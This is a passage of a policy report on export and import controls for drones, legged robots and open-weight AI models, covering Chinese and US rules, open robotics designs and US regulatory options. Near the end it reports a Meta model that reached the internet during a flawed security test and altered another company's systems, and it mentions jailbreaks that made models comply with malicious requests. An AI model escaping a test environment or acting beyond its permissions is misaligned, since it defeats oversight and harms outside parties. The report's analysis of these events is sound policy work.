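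The controls do not seem to have delayed production for long. Leaked documents showed that the factory at Alabuga, in central Russia, planned to build 6,000 Shahed-type drones by about September 2025. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that the factory had made 2,738 in 2023 and another 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, which would put it about a year ahead of schedule. It might have made more without the controls, but nobody can observe that directly.

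### China's controls on drones and parts

Russia found most of its replacements in China. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Russia gets nearly 90% of its Western-sanctioned critical technology from China, up from 80% a year earlier. Chinese policy therefore matters at least as much as American policy for the supply of drone parts.

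China has revised its drone controls three times since 2023, and the last two revisions loosened some rules while tightening others. The table is based on Guo's account.

| Announced | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Powerful engines, some radar, long-range radios and anti-drone systems; temporary controls on some drones over 7 kg | Nothing |
| July 2024 | Precise motion sensors; knowing exports of any drone for military use | Temporary controls on ordinary consumer drones; some cameras and other optical equipment |
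| October 2026 | Certain motors, speed controllers and propeller blades; technology for flight control and navigation | Endurance limit for a full licence raised from one hour to three; spraying limit raised from 20 litres to 80 |

The 2026 revision also deleted the ban on knowingly exporting drones for military use. Guo notes that China's general export law still applies where goods could harm its national security or help terrorists or makers of weapons of mass destruction. As he describes it, that law is narrower than a ban on every military use.

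China's Ministry of Commerce set the new limits in *Announcement No. 49* (2026), and they took effect on 18 November. An engine needs a licence if its maximum continuous power exceeds 16 kilowatts. A Shahed's engine is well above that. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Licensed, not banned* that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, found the engines of Russia's version on the control list. Vlasiuk thanked China for the controls but said that the list still lacked some critical parts.

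Motors need a licence only if they meet four conditions at once, including a power of at least 3 kilowatts and a speed of no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute. These limits cover motors for large agricultural and cargo drones. An FPV drone's small motors spin several times faster, so the trade that supplies most of the drones at the front can continue.

Listed parts can still reach Russia. China listed powerful drone engines in 2023, yet in July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engines were reaching a Russian drone maker in shipments labelled as industrial cooling units. The 2026 announcement addresses this kind of fraud by making exporters declare the specifications of goods close to a limit. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they check a doubtful declaration. The rule had been in force for less than three weeks by early December, too short a time to show whether officers will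 use that power against Russia's suppliers.

Ukraine also depends on China for drone parts. In May 2025 Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia, which China denied. Hood reports in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* that Ukrainian manufacturers still need critical Chinese components, and that Ukraine obtained a waiver of EU procurement rules as a result. China could therefore reduce both armies' supply of parts by enforcing its export rules, or favour one side by enforcing them selectively.

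China has used the same leverage on American companies. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a Californian drone maker that bought its batteries from a Chinese supplier. Skydio had to ration customers to one battery per drone and expected to wait until spring 2025 for new suppliers. In June 2026 China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten more American organisations, including the drone company Red Cat Holdings, according to *Ministry of Commerce: 10 U.S. entities added to export control list* (2026). The order also forbids people in other countries from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to these organisations, much as American rules restrict resales of American goods.

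In August, China began applying stricter rules to every licence application for exporting controlled drones and parts to the United States (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.*, 2026). These exports cannot use the quicker procedure that the October announcement offers for drones with less than three hours' endurance. American manufacturers were already adapting to new domestic rules when the change came (McNabb, *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, 2026).

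### US limits on Chinese drones

Those rules restrict imports and have a different purpose from export controls. The United States is trying to keep Chinese drones out of its market because officials fear the drones could collect data for China or leave American users dependent on Chinese suppliers.

The main tool is the Covered List, the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) list of communications equipment that security agencies consider too risky. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before import or sale, and a device on the list cannot get it. The FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components in December 2025 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the ban formally applies to every foreign country, but that most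 observers thought it was aimed at DJI and other Chinese makers.

The listing did not affect the large stock of existing drones. Shops could keep importing and selling models the FCC had already authorised, and owners could keep flying them. Within weeks the FCC also exempted drones the Pentagon had cleared and those that qualified as American-made, which generally means American parts make up more than 65% of the cost. Holland & Knight's *FCC Exempts Certain Drones from Covered List* gives the original end date of these exemptions as 1 January 2027. A later FCC notice continued them.

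Wiley's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025) includes flight controllers (the small computers that run an autopilot) and "any associated software" in its list of critical components. That wording could matter to an American company that sells a controller with foreign code on it. It is much harder to apply to ArduPilot itself, which has contributors in many countries and which users can install after buying the hardware.

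In July 2026 the FCC proposed ending imports and marketing of drones already authorised and on sale from nine companies, as sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law – FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban* (2026) explains. Some sellers may have been avoiding the earlier limits by relabelling drones. *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026) describes suspicions that several companies were selling DJI's products as their own.

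A further proposal, from August, would treat a drone as "military-grade" if it had any one of seven capabilities, including thermal imaging and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026), three DJI consumer models would lose their authorisation because they use lidar to avoid obstacles. Timm objects in *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (2026) that search-and-rescue teams, firefighters and building inspectors rely on thermal cameras. The proposal was still pending on 1 December.

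Since 3 September, the United States has also charged a 25% tariff on most imported drones and a 100% tariff on those that weigh more than 25 kilograms or carry thermal cameras, with lower rates for several allies. Arnold & Porter reports that a 25% tariff on further components will follow in February 2027. The government wants companies to make drones and parts in the United States, and it offers temporary tariff relief to those that build factories there.

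None of this reduces the number of Chinese drones that armies or armed groups elsewhere can buy. If the policy creates a large American parts industry, it will weaken China's leverage over companies such as Skydio. Until then, American manufacturers face both Chinese licensing and American tariffs, which could make their drones more expensive and slower to arrive.

### Whether open technology arms small groups

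Non-state groups also benefit from cheap parts and free software. In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that terrorists and insurgents are arming themselves with modern technology because so much innovation is now open. Governments developed nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft in secret and could keep them from most other people. She considers drones more like dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction and which anarchists soon used for bombings.

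Cronin tries to predict which technologies violent groups will adopt. These technologies tend to be cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and useful for many things besides violence. They are rarely the newest, because groups wait until a product is reliable and widely sold, then find a use for it that its makers did not expect. Small drones fit this description closely, and open-source autopilots make them fit it better by letting users change what the drone does without asking the manufacturer.

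The Islamic State's use of drones is the clearest evidence for her argument. In 2016 and 2017 the group dropped small explosives from modified commercial quadcopters in Iraq and Syria. Don Rassler of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center estimated that the attacks peaked at between 60 and 100 a month. DJI responded with software that stopped its drones from flying over much of the region. Such a limit works only while the manufacturer controls the software, and no manufacturer has that control over an open-source autopilot.

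The group needed more than drones. Rassler traced a supply network that bought equipment through companies in several countries, and the group also had workshops, trained crews and a city to operate from. Its drone campaign shrank once it lost its territory. Yemen's Houthi movement has used drones for longer and at far greater range, but a state sponsor gave it much of what it could not get from open technology. Conflict Armament Research found that some of the Houthis' drones matched an Iranian design.

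In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that effective drone warfare requires industry, organisation and supporting infrastructure that most states lack and small groups are even less likely to have. Their article was mainly about large, sophisticated drones, and the war in Ukraine has since shown that cheap ones can do great damage. But the war also supports their point about organisation, since armies there constantly train pilots, replace losses, and change radios and software as the enemy adapts.

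In Myanmar, rebels surprised the army in 2023 with modified commercial drones and home-made ones, which helped them capture many of its positions. Open technology gave the rebels an early lead, but the army regained much of the advantage by buying more drones and jammers from abroad, which the rebels could not match.

Cronin and her critics are partly measuring different things. A single attack with a few drones requires far less than a campaign of thousands, and controls on parts do less to prevent it. Suppliers, customs officers and foreign intelligence services can notice an army's orders for a million motors, whereas a small group can buy the twenty it needs in ordinary shops. The skill required to fly the drones is a bigger obstacle for such a group, but software that steadies the aircraft and follows a target by itself is gradually reducing that requirement.

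## Walking and humanoid robots built from open designs

A humanoid robot needs twenty or more motors, compared with four for a small drone. Each motor needs gears strong enough to carry part of the robot's weight, and the robot falls over if it mistimes a step. For decades only well-funded laboratories could build one. By 2026 anyone could download plans for a small humanoid, a simulator for teaching it to walk and a model for controlling its hands. The parts still come from factories, many of them in China. In 2026 both China and the United States adopted rules aimed at walking robots.

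### Designs and simulators

*Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a humanoid robot designed for others to copy. It is about 80 centimetres tall and weighs about 16 kilograms. Builders can make the body and gearboxes on a desktop 3D printer and buy the other parts online, and the hardware costs less than $5,000. The mechanical design, the code that runs on the robot and the software for training it are all public. Because printed plastic is weaker than metal, the designers used cycloidal gears, which spread the load over many teeth, and tested the joints for durability. The robot is useful for research and teaching but far too small to carry a soldier's pack.

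US export law generally does not restrict plans for robots once they are public. It makes an exception for machine-ready gun files, which remain restricted, but has no similar exception for files used to print a gearbox.

Robot arms are cheaper still. Hugging Face publishes LeRobot, a free software library for training robots, and supports the SO-101, a printable arm whose parts cost a little over $100. To train the arm, the user moves a second arm by hand while the first copies it and cameras record the scene. A few dozen recordings can be enough to teach it a simple task.

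Robots usually learn to walk in simulation. MuJoCo, which Google DeepMind maintains, and Nvidia's Isaac Lab are free programs that calculate how a robot's body would respond to its motors. They can train thousands of virtual copies at once by reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used for R1. The score for each moment typically includes a term like this, with speeds in metres a second:

reward = exp(−(target speed − actual speed)² ÷ 0.25)

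If the target speed is 1 metre a second, a robot moving at 0.9 scores 0.96 and one moving at 0.5 scores 0.37. Other terms in the score penalise falls and jerky movements. The designer also varies the floor's friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors between simulated copies, because the real robot never quite matches the simulated one.

In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot in simulation, using a single graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for walking on flat ground and 20 minutes for rough ground. The Berkeley team also trained its walking controller in simulation, and it worked on the real robot without further training. Controls on large shipments of AI chips do little to stop work that needs only one processor.

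### Models that turn images into movement

Simulation is less reliable for hands, because it is hard to calculate how a shirt will fold or a wet cup will slip. Developers therefore rely heavily on recordings of people guiding robots through tasks. They use the recordings to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

A team led by Stanford researchers built OpenVLA on Meta's Llama 2 and released it in June 2024. For each movement, the model produces seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 steps and picks a step much as a language model picks the next word. Nvidia designed GR00T N1 for humanoids. One part of the model interprets the scene about ten times a second, and another generates motor commands 120 times a second.

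| | OpenVLA | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Training data | 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations | Robot demonstrations, videos of people and simulated data |
| Training time | 21,500 hours on A100 chips | About 50,000 hours on H100 chips |
| Test | 17 tasks, 10 attempts each, on a desktop arm | Picking, placing and two-handed tasks on a Fourier GR-1 humanoid |
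| Success rate | 71%, against 51% for Google's closed RT-2-X | 77%, against 46% for an older method |
| Price of the test robot | About $3,500 | Reportedly about $150,000 |

OpenVLA cost about $43,000 to train, assuming $2 per chip-hour, so a university could afford to repeat the work. It succeeded in 120 of 170 attempts, which gives its score a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Its lead over RT-2-X, a model eight times its size, is therefore unlikely to be luck.

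GR00T N1 had extra training on demonstrations of the test tasks. With only a tenth of those demonstrations, its success rate fell to 43%. That is still above the older method's 10%, but the drop shows how much these models depend on examples of the particular job.

In 2025 an improved training method raised OpenVLA's average score on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1%. But LIBERO-Plus, which introduced a harder version of the test, found that modest changes to conditions such as the camera angle or the robot's starting position could cut models' scores from 95% to below 30%. Nvidia reported that a Unitree G1 humanoid running GR00T N1.5 placed familiar objects correctly in almost 99% of attempts, up from 44% with N1, and unfamiliar objects in 84%.

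Results are less encouraging when models are tested away from the developer's own robots. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data and published the weights in February 2025. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania then tested a version of π0 on everyday tasks in their own laboratory. Over more than 300 attempts, it got about 42% of the way through a task on average, and it sometimes froze. Its successor, π0.5, was trained partly on recordings made in about 100 homes. The company showed it tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes.

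Outside the laboratory, open models can sort objects, fold laundry or clear a table if someone has trained them for the job and stays nearby to help. They can't yet be trusted to do unfamiliar work alone, and none of these tests involved rain, rubble or an enemy. Walking is more mature than handling objects, so a robot that carries a camera or a load under remote control is much closer to military use than one that works with its hands.

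### Unitree and the pledge not to arm robots

Most people who want a walking robot buy one rather than build it. In 2025, Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, sold its Go2 robot dog from about $1,600, its G1 humanoid from about $16,000 and the smaller R1 from $5,900. The company says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year. It listed its shares in Shanghai in 2026.

Unitree publishes control software, simulation models, training code, recorded demonstrations and some AI models. It has also released plans for Qmini, a small 3D-printable two-legged robot that uses motors Unitree sells. These releases make its products more useful to researchers, but they do not include everything a competitor would need to manufacture its commercial robots.

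Knowledge has also flowed from the United States to China. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had helped fund. In 2018 Ben Katz, then a student at MIT, published a design for a cheap, powerful robot joint, and Chinese suppliers later sold motors based on it. An import ban in 2026 could not remove the knowledge that Chinese companies already had.

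In October 2022 Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics organisations in an open letter promising that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". They also promised not to help others do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. The letter sets no penalties, and the signatories cannot control what a buyer attaches to a robot. These limits matter most for a company that sells thousands of cheap machines through shops and distributors.

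Armies have attached weapons to such robots anyway. At a Moscow arms fair in August 2022, before the pledge, a Russian company showed a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher. The robot looked like a Unitree Go1 under a black cover. In 2023 US Marines tested a training launcher on a robot that also appeared to be a Unitree. Chinese soldiers displayed robot dogs with rifles during an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024. Unitree has said that it does not sell to China's army, but an army can buy through a dealer. The heavier "robot wolves" in Beijing's military parade in September 2025 came from a state arms company.

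Those were exhibitions, tests and exercises, which show only that a robot can carry a weapon. Known combat use is more modest. In 2024, Ukrainian soldiers began using small robot dogs with cameras to look into trenches and buildings without risking a person. Wheeled and tracked robots do far more of the work on the ground, such as carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. A Go2 costs several times as much as a typical FPV drone and is much slower, so an army needs a particular reason to send one.

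### Where control over parts could work

Anyone who copies an open design still needs parts, and the suppliers differ greatly in how easily a buyer can replace them.

| Part | Leading suppliers | Existing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and complete joints | Unitree and other Chinese companies; Maxon in Switzerland | China will license some powerful joints from 29 December 2026 |
| Precision gears | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco in Japan; Leaderdrive in China | Few that affect ordinary robot gears |
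| Rare-earth magnets | Chinese companies, which make about 90%; a few in Japan | Chinese licences for magnets with certain heavy rare earths |
| Onboard computers | Nvidia; Chinese companies such as Horizon Robotics | US limits on the most powerful chips |
| Sensors | Hesai and RoboSense in China for lidar; RealSense in the United States for depth cameras | Mainly some thermal cameras and precise motion sensors |

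Magnets are the strongest chokepoint. Strong, compact electric motors need them, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help the magnets stay strong when a motor gets hot. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for these two metals, five others and magnets containing them. That May, its magnet exports were about 74% lower than a year earlier. Elon Musk said that the controls had affected work on Tesla's Optimus humanoid and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. Exports had recovered by late summer, showing that China could restrict the supply quickly and then restore it.

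The effect of export controls on magnets depends on how many robots someone wants to build. Assuming each humanoid takes 3 kilograms of magnets, a factory making 100,000 robots a year needs 300 tonnes, and officials would notice an order of that size. A group building ten robots needs 30 kilograms, which it could take from scrapped motors or buy from a dealer. By comparison, China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024.

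Gears give governments less leverage. Japanese companies lead in the most precise ones, but Unitree's robots use simpler gears, and the Berkeley robot uses 3D-printed ones. The United States is badly placed to restrict others. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) finds that the country imports about half of its machine tools and has no company confirmed to make small-gear grinding machines in volume.

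American leverage is greatest in onboard computers, but the chip controls mostly miss them. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer launched in 2025 at $3,499, performs about 1,035 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. By the measure used for data-centre chips:

TPP ≈ 1,035 × 4 ≈ 4,100

The 2023 rules set their main limit at a total processing performance of 4,800 and generally exempted slower chips not meant for data centres, so Nvidia could sell Thor to Chinese robot makers. BIS could lower the limit, which would hurt companies running large models on the robot itself. But a walking controller can run on a cheap computer from almost any supplier.

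China has gone further by requiring export licences for the robots themselves. Its commerce ministry and customs agency published Announcement No. 63 on 30 November 2026, and the rules take effect on 29 December. A four-legged robot needs a licence if it meets any one of several thresholds, including a weight of 80 kilograms with its battery, a top speed of 20 km/h, a range of 15 kilometres or the ability to climb 30 centimetres. Unitree's B2, an industrial robot dog, weighs about 60 kilograms but would need a licence because its advertised speed is 6 metres a second, or 21.6 km/h. Joints made for listed robots need a licence if they exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram.

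The hardware controls don't cover two-legged robots such as the G1 unless they can join together into a listed machine. But the software controls cover software for every kind of legged robot, including operating systems, simulators and systems for collecting data and training models. Listed know-how includes knowledge about robot hands, navigation and coordinating groups of robots.

The announcement exempts motion-control know-how for basic research but, unlike China's draft rules for AI models, does not mention open-source releases. Unitree's published training code may therefore carry more legal risk than the robots it controls. That risk will depend largely on whether officials treat a new public release as an export.

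According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the ministry justified the rules by citing the robots' use in reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2%. The fall reflects investors' worries about sales, and it will take months of licensing decisions to show how much the rules restrict exports.

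### US measures against foreign robots

Most American measures control what Americans can buy. The broadest came on 28 July 2026, when the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which it had already used against foreign drones. New devices in this category cannot get the authorisation they need for sale unless the Pentagon approves them. The category covers mobile robots over 2 kilograms that use sensors, wireless connections and AI to move by themselves, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026).

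The bar depends on where a robot is produced, so it applies to German robots as well as Chinese ones. According to LexBlog (2026), a robot counts as foreign-produced if it fails the Buy American test for domestic goods. Suppose an American company assembles a robot in Texas from $10,000 worth of parts, $4,000 of them Chinese. Its American content is 60%, below the roughly 65% the test generally requires, so the company would need an exemption to get a new model authorised.

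The government's stated reason is that foreign states could use networked robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. Some evidence supports this concern. In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw that let someone within Bluetooth range take over several Unitree models, and an infected robot could then attack others nearby. Another team found that a G1 sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes. Neither finding shows that the Chinese government used the access.

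Companies may still import and sell models that the FCC approved before the ban (DLA Piper, *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List*, 2026). Unitree told investors that its main existing products remained authorised but that future ones might be shut out (Ma, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, 2026). The ban also does little about open designs, because FCC rules let people build up to five devices for their own use without authorisation, provided that they do not use a kit.

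Much of the harm from the US import ban may fall on American researchers. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that US software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots. An Omdia analyst expected little overall effect on Chinese makers, many of which were already looking to Europe, according to Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*.

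The Commerce Department has also investigated imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security. In the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), President Trump ordered 180 days of trade talks instead of immediate tariffs. The inquiry found that American factories could not meet domestic demand. Bob Little, a former robotics executive quoted by the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia, worries most about American supplies of sensors, actuators and precision gears. Tariffs on those parts could make American robots more expensive before new factories open.

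| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List | In force since 28 July | New foreign-made models in the US market |
| Section 232 | Talks due to run until 26 April 2027 | Possibly imports, through tariffs or other limits |
| Section 163 of the House defence bill | Passed by the House; no final text released | Pentagon purchase, lease and use of humanoids linked to adversaries |
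| American Security Robotics Act | A bill | Federal purchase and use of robots from foreign entities of concern |
| GUARD Act | A bill | US imports of Chinese humanoids and robot dogs that fail a security review |

The House's defence bill is narrower than the GUARD Act, as Chen (2026) explains in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. It does not restrict commercial sales, but the FCC restricted them five days after his article appeared. The GUARD Act would also list any robot that agencies failed to review within a year, according to the House China Select Committee's *Endorsements for the GUARD Act*. For new models, the FCC has already done most of what the GUARD Act proposes. The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, would cover other federal agencies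 as well as the Pentagon.

None of these measures stops Unitree from selling a robot to an army in another country, or anyone from downloading a robot's plans. In May 2025, leaders of the House China committee asked the administration to consider several ways of listing Unitree. Humanoid.guide reports that the government has since identified the company as having links to China's military and barred it from Pentagon contracts, another limit on American purchases.

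Putting Unitree on the Entity List would restrict what American companies could sell to it, including many ordinary computer parts. Nvidia announced a research partnership with Unitree in June 2026, which a listing would have made very difficult. A listing could slow Unitree's work on robots that run large AI models, at least until it adapted them to Chinese chips. It would affect the cheap robot dogs that armies have already tried less, since Unitree makes their motors itself and can buy simpler computers in China.

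## US policy options for open-weight models

US law can stop American companies, but not Chinese ones, from publishing models. This limits every proposal in Washington, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The problem became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 packed "a year’s worth of unresolved AI policy debate" into one news cycle, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026).

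### Monitoring, with the power to act later

The mildest proposal came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president. President Biden had asked for a study of open weights in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). In its July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with thresholds, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to some models. The NTIA judged models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks.

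If officials learn that an open model is dangerous from what people do with it, they have learned too late, because nobody can recall the model. But closed models usually gain an ability first, so testing them can give some months of warning. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, told the NTIA that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag before comparable open models appeared. By July 2026 the lag in cybersecurity was still only four to seven months. If Congress began drafting a law when a closed model crossed a threshold, an open model would probably catch up before the law passed. The NTIA's plan therefore works only if the government already has the legal power to act.

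The government also lost a source of information when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department still tests models, including Chinese ones. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In practice, the policy is still to monitor models, but the government has not published a threshold at which it would restrict a release.

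### Licensing publication

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS require licences for AI systems that threaten national security, including open ones. The bill would also have let BIS stop Americans from working with foreigners on such systems. The committee approved it by 43 votes to 3, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

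Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a broader bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. It would ban exporting AI technology to China, importing AI technology from China, and conducting joint research. Because the bill covers imports, an American who downloaded DeepSeek's weights could face prison. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

BIS could also try to act without Congress. Section 734.7 already keeps machine-ready files for making guns under export control after publication, and a new paragraph could do the same for the weights of models above a set level of ability in hacking or biology. Cremean argues that courts will uphold BIS's decisions on exports, but a court might want clearer instructions from Congress before letting the agency require licenses to publish a whole class of software.

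A rule that open weights no longer count as published would affect Chinese models too. The Export Administration Regulations cover everything inside the United States, so they would apply to Chinese weights on an American server. Hugging Face might need a licence to let someone in France download Kimi K3, while a Chinese website could offer the same file without one.

An essay in Just Security argues that export controls do little about misuse by Americans, and proposes deciding model by model which ones are safe to release. The objection that foreign developers would keep publishing their models is harder to answer. BIS could respond by requiring licenses only for models stronger than the best one already public, much as the AI Diffusion Rule did for closed models. But this requirement would seldom apply while Chinese developers led in open models.

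An earlier dispute over RISC-V shows what can happen when one country restricts open technology. RISC-V, which researchers at Berkeley began developing in 2010, is an open standard for a processor's instruction set, the list of basic commands the chip understands. Anyone may design chips that follow it without paying a fee. In October 2023 several members of Congress urged the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V, arguing that it could help China design chips without American intellectual property. One of them, Mike Gallagher, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working on it with Chinese organisations.

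The RISC-V standard was already public, so a licence rule could have restricted only further cooperation. The foundation that maintains the standard had moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about American trade restrictions. Under a licence rule, Chinese engineers could have kept working with European colleagues, and American companies would have had less say in the standard. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but the Biden administration did not impose the rule.

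The parallel with RISC-V is closer for open-source software than for large models. RISC-V depends on cooperation between many companies, whereas one company usually trains a model and decides whether to release it. A company with thousands of chips and employees in the United States also can't move abroad as easily as a foundation. A US licence requirement could therefore stop an American release, but not a Chinese release of the same quality.

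### Whether model weights are speech

Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise the constitutional question that the encryption and gun cases left open. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mostly not speech because people don't use them to communicate. In his example of a toy model, anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code, but even an expert can learn nothing from the weights, which are a list of numbers, until a computer runs or analyses them. This makes weights more like object code, which Judge Fletcher expressly left out of her ruling for Bernstein.

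One reply is that weights are scientific data, which can be just as unreadable. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to learn about the world. That is true of most downloads, but some researchers study weights to learn how models work. Under Judge Krause's 2026 ruling on gun files, courts should ask who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. By that test, a laboratory that released weights for other researchers to study would have a stronger claim than a company that released a product.

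An essay in Lawfare disagrees and argues for applying strict scrutiny to rules on language models because developers train them on a huge body of speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a rule is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest, and most rules fail. The essay's premise is doubtful, since training a model on speech doesn't make every use of the model speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that even a chatbot's output was speech.

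Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, since the government could not ban a video game just because its object code isn't speech. He thinks this would rarely matter, because most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud. He also accepts that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation. A court would then apply the lenient test from the draft-card case, and the government could still win.

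If a court treated weights as speech, a rule based on what a model can do would probably face the same lenient test. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning to uphold the ban on distributing DVD-unlocking software. The licensing procedure could be harder to defend, because it stops publication before a court has found any harm. Fletcher's panel rejected the encryption rules for procedural flaws, including the lack of court review. The Export Control Reform Act still exempts BIS from the law people normally use to challenge agency decisions, though they can argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

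A 2002 Supreme Court ruling helps the government. The Court held that a permit system for public parks did not need all the safeguards it had required for film censorship, because permits did not depend on what speakers wanted to say. The system still needed adequate standards and access to a court. A licence requirement based on a model's measured hacking ability might count as similarly neutral.

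Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. BIS could publish the test a model must pass, let the developer release the model if officials miss a short deadline, and allow a quick appeal to a court. Such a system, limited to a few dangerous models, would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, while a power to refuse any release on general national security grounds would be much more vulnerable.

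### Testing before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on voluntary tests. Officials were to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

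The order says that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing of new models, but this does not remove the government's powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

Officials went over the testing framework with technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it exempted open-weight models. Xinhua reports that the tests were for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but that open models might be reviewed later if their abilities increased sharply.

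The exemption covers the models for which testing before release matters most. Anthropic could improve Fable's safeguards after Amazon reported a jailbreak, but the developer of an open model can't change the copies that people have downloaded. The best argument for the exemption is that open models still trail closed ones, so officials have probably already seen the same abilities in a closed model. That argument fails if an open model catches up or is unusually strong in some area.

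MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for ending the exemption for open-weight models, which he attributes partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet during a security test because a testing company had set up the test wrongly, and then altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no reason why Meta's plan to release the weights of version 1.2 should exempt that model from testing.

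Before a developer releases an open model, testers can remove its safeguards and measure what it can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the result is alarming, the developer can withhold the weights. Critics say testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards on closed models, which is true but doesn't make testing the safeguards any more useful.

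The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system and notes that its coverage of models was still unclear in October. On 29 September the White House also announced an accord with AI companies. The vice president presented the accord as a way to work with the industry instead of regulating it, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

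### Entity List action and procurement bans

The administration has also threatened Chinese developers directly. A panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held back the listing. In July the government threatened to list Moonshot, but by mid-October it had not listed Moonshot or any other Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

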